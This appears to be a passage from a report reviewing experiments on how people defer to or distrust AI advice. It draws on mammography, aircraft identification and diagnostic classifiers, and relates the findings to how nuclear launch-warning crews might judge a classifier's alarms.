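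The experiment's design encouraged trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, before 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment does not show that opacity caused the deference, because the radiologists could see the whole mammogram, and RSNA's pictures of the display show a heat map that they could turn on and off.

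An AI's false alarm can sway inexperienced people more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 7 times in 30, compared with 19 in 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in 30 with or without the AI.

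People can also defer to a machine when it raises no alarm. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 experiment in which Yan Chen's team tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without the AI. They also looked at these cases slightly less. But when the AI marked healthy tissue, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of the scans, compared with 21 per cent without it. The marks came with scores, and in one example the highest was only 35 per cent, which may have reassured them. A classifier that gives no alarm during a real attack could similarly discourage operators from looking at the infrared image, a danger that the debate about false alarms tends to leave out.

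The largest experiment on a military task had more ambiguous results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In each round, participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

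People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better-judged reliance among people who know a lot. But the fall from 25 to 16 per cent could equally mean that people with the most background are more sceptical of all advice. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence of discernment. When they received advice that could correct or mislead them, accuracy was higher among those with more background in AI, rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

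Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot identify the aircraft has no good way to judge the advice, and neither does an operator who is given only a score. But neither the supposed AI nor the supposed analyst gave reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether reasons would have helped.

### Evidence of distrust

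In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie a payment to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. One task involved forecasting how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

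*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting warning crews adjust a classifier's scores might therefore reduce their distrust, but it wouldn't help them find the scores that needed adjusting.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the best-known contrary result. Participants estimated quantities in a picture, the popularity of songs and how attractive people would find each other, then received advice that they believed came from an algorithm or from other people. Lay people followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

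These findings are compatible because people in Dietvorst's experiments had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues note that those experiments are about the effect of seeing errors, though others often cite them as evidence about how people use algorithms in general. People's preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. A warning officer who has looked at the data is likewise choosing between the classifier's judgement and their own.

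Expertise may not teach operators when to trust an algorithm. In their final experiment, Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. The professionals behaved more like operators who are sceptical of algorithms in general than like operators who can tell good advice from bad.

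*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also used the aircraft test, comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, adjusted for skill at the task and other differences.

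The cadets may simply have been less willing to change their minds. Across all advice, right or wrong, they switched about half as often as the public. But they switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. Test history is a reasonable basis for choosing between systems, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular output.

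Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is probably unsound. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible kinds of round came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

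### Learning why an aid makes mistakes

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested what happens when people understand a machine's errors, which none of the experiments above did. They ran three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at photographs of the terrain around Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer.

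The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were. Students who also learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more. The explanation was simply that the aid looked for human shapes, and other things, such as the shading of a tree, sometimes have a similar shape.

This is some of the most direct evidence that opacity causes distrust. An unexplained mistake could mean that the aid was faulty in any number of ways, whereas one caused by a tree's shadow suggests a limited fault. But knowing the reason made the students trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it. The explanation applied to the aid in general and did not identify the photographs on which it was wrong, and the results give no sign that it made the students better at judging when to trust the aid.

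Knowing why a machine errs could, in principle, make operators more forgiving of its past mistakes and also help them catch new ones. A student who knew that tree shadows could fool the aid could have looked for one in each photograph before accepting its verdict. A warning crew who learn that their classifier mistakes sunlit cloud for rocket plumes might forgive its last false alarm, check the sun's position at the next one, or both. The officers who quickly resolved the second NORAD alarm of June 1980 had recognised a particular error, which is more useful than a general account of why a machine fails.

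### How three hospital departments handled unexplained results

Laboratory participants have to respond to whatever the experimenter shows them, but people at work can develop their own ways of dealing with an opaque system, or ignore it. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied this in a large American hospital and published the results in 2022. Radiologists in three departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer, and estimate the maturity of children's bones.

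The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came with no explanation. This made the radiologists in all three departments less certain. They could not tell whether they had missed something or the AI was wrong, and finding out took time.

Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed what the researchers call interrogation practices: they went back to the scan, compared the AI's result with their own reading and tried to work out what might explain the difference. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this.

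The prediction of distrust therefore fits two of the three departments, although all three had opaque tools. The lung specialists neither deferred to the AI nor ignored it, which is close to what a warning centre would want. They did this without an explanation tool, but they relied on having the scan, so an operator who sees only a fused score could not do the same.

The study describes how people worked but does not measure how often they were right, so it cannot show that the lung specialists caught more of the AI's errors. Radiologists could also ignore their tools, which military procedure might not allow. But warning crews could practise this kind of questioning on the fires and test launches they routinely see, when they have hours to work out why the classifier disagreed with them.

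### When the event is rare

Someone judging a launch warning should consider how rare attacks are. Giving too little weight to that rarity would be an example of base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a classifier's training data make a rare event look common.

In their online experiment, 46 lay people decided from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions said that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe. Participants answered, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. For half the experiment, the AI was a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other half, it was a model trained on about 96,000 dengue cases and 11,000 cases of the other two diseases combined. Participants did not know about this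 difference.

The researchers measured how often people who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right gave up their answer when the AI was wrong.

| Model's training data | Adopted the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each disease | 55% | 42% |
| Mostly dengue | 12% | 25% |

People clearly trusted the dengue-heavy model less. They also seem to have become worse at choosing when to follow it, although the columns come from different cases and are not strictly comparable. Yet they still picked up the model's bias. Compared with the other model's advice, its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. Over the 60 cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice.

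von Felten and colleagues describe the low figure of 12 per cent as under-reliance by people who had noticed a systematic error. There is a more charitable explanation. The cases for this model included an unusually large number of dengue patients, but participants had just read that dengue was very rare. Someone who took that seriously should have doubted a diagnosis of dengue, including a correct one. By design, half of all the advice was also wrong.

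A warning crew would be in a similar position if their classifier, like the one in the worked example on fused scores, overstated the chance of an attack because of its training data. They would be right to discount its reports, but they would then also discount a true one unless they had separate evidence for it. If the crew responded like von Felten's participants, years of exaggerated scores might also make ordinary events look more threatening to them, even as they stopped trusting the classifier.

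### What pushes operators towards acceptance or rejection

A long run without visible errors encourages deference. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Dietvorst and Dzindolet found that a visible error discourages deference. Serious false alarms are so rare that a crew's attitude may depend largely on whether people still remember the last one. Operators can also distrust a new system before they have seen it fail, as Petrov did with Oko.

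Experts generally accept less machine advice than novices do. This scepticism improved discrimination among the very experienced mammogram readers, who had images to examine, but reduced accuracy among Logg's national security professionals. An experienced officer who sees only a score might therefore be more sceptical than a novice but no better at spotting a false alarm.

Busy people check less and tend to rely on the machine's track record, as students did in the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues. In the aircraft experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or a less clear picture. A busy crew with a classifier that had never raised a serious false alarm would probably accept its first one. If it had already raised several, the crew might ignore the next alarm even if it were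 real.

Fear of blame could make officers either more or less likely to defer to the classifier. An officer who wrongly overrides it bears the responsibility alone, while one who passes on a false alarm can point to the system. This favours deference, especially when the officer has no reason for the override to record in the log. But if superiors punish false alarms more than delays, officers will tend to wait. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. It isn't obvious whether rejecting an alarm in a warning centre would count as action or inaction.

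Making people answerable for the result may reduce their errors rather than only shift the balance between deference and distrust. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of automation bias for nuclear safety specialists, reports experiments in which people who felt personally accountable followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag. Merely complying with a procedure did not protect them in the same way. A rule that an officer must confirm every score could therefore achieve little if the officer treats it as a formality.

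Crews may not be much safer than individuals. According to Stein, teams were no better than single people at responding to irregularities that automation had not flagged. Officers' predictions of their own behavior are also unreliable. In one set of flight simulations, pilots who had said they would never shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so when they received one.

### Which studies varied opacity itself

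Few of these studies compared people who could see a machine's reasons with people who could not, which is the comparison needed to show that opacity causes deference or distrust.

| Study | What varied | Separate results for right and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Whether the suggestion was right; readers' experience | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Source of the advice, its described testing and whether it was right | Mostly no |
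| Dietvorst and colleagues | Whether people had seen the algorithm perform | No |
| Logg and colleagues | Whether advice seemed to come from an algorithm or people | No |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Whether people knew why the aid might err | No, but separate results for better and worse aids |
| Lebovitz and colleagues | Department and type of tool, all of them opaque | No |
| von Felten and colleagues | Balance of the training data | Yes |

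Of the experiments in the table, only Dzindolet's varied opacity. People accepted fewer of the aid's verdicts when they knew less about its errors, which counts against the simple claim that opacity makes people defer. But this is one set of experiments with students, and it varied what they knew about the aid's general weakness, not about the reasons for each verdict.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane's team had six radiologists read 200 mammogram examinations alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with both recommendations and heat maps to explain them. The researchers had secretly altered 30 per cent of the recommendations. When the recommendation came first, the radiologists deferred less if the AI was less opaque, following the altered recommendations in 36 per cent of cases without heat maps and 18 per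 cent with them.

The radiologists seem to have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than suspicious of everything. On the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 90 per cent with the AI and heat maps, compared with 86 per cent alone. This is more favourable than the result of the earlier trial of hospital clinicians, in which heat maps restored little of the accuracy lost to a biased model. But the session with heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists had read the same examinations twice and worked with the AI once, so they may have learned where to doubt it. Reading the image before seeing the recommendation also gave them little protection, since they still changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 34 per cent of cases.

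In most of these studies, people could look at a scan, a photograph or a list of symptoms as well as the machine's verdict. The closest test of a verdict without such evidence is the first alarm experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Some students ignored nearly all the alarms and others responded to some of them, though none had a way to tell which were true.
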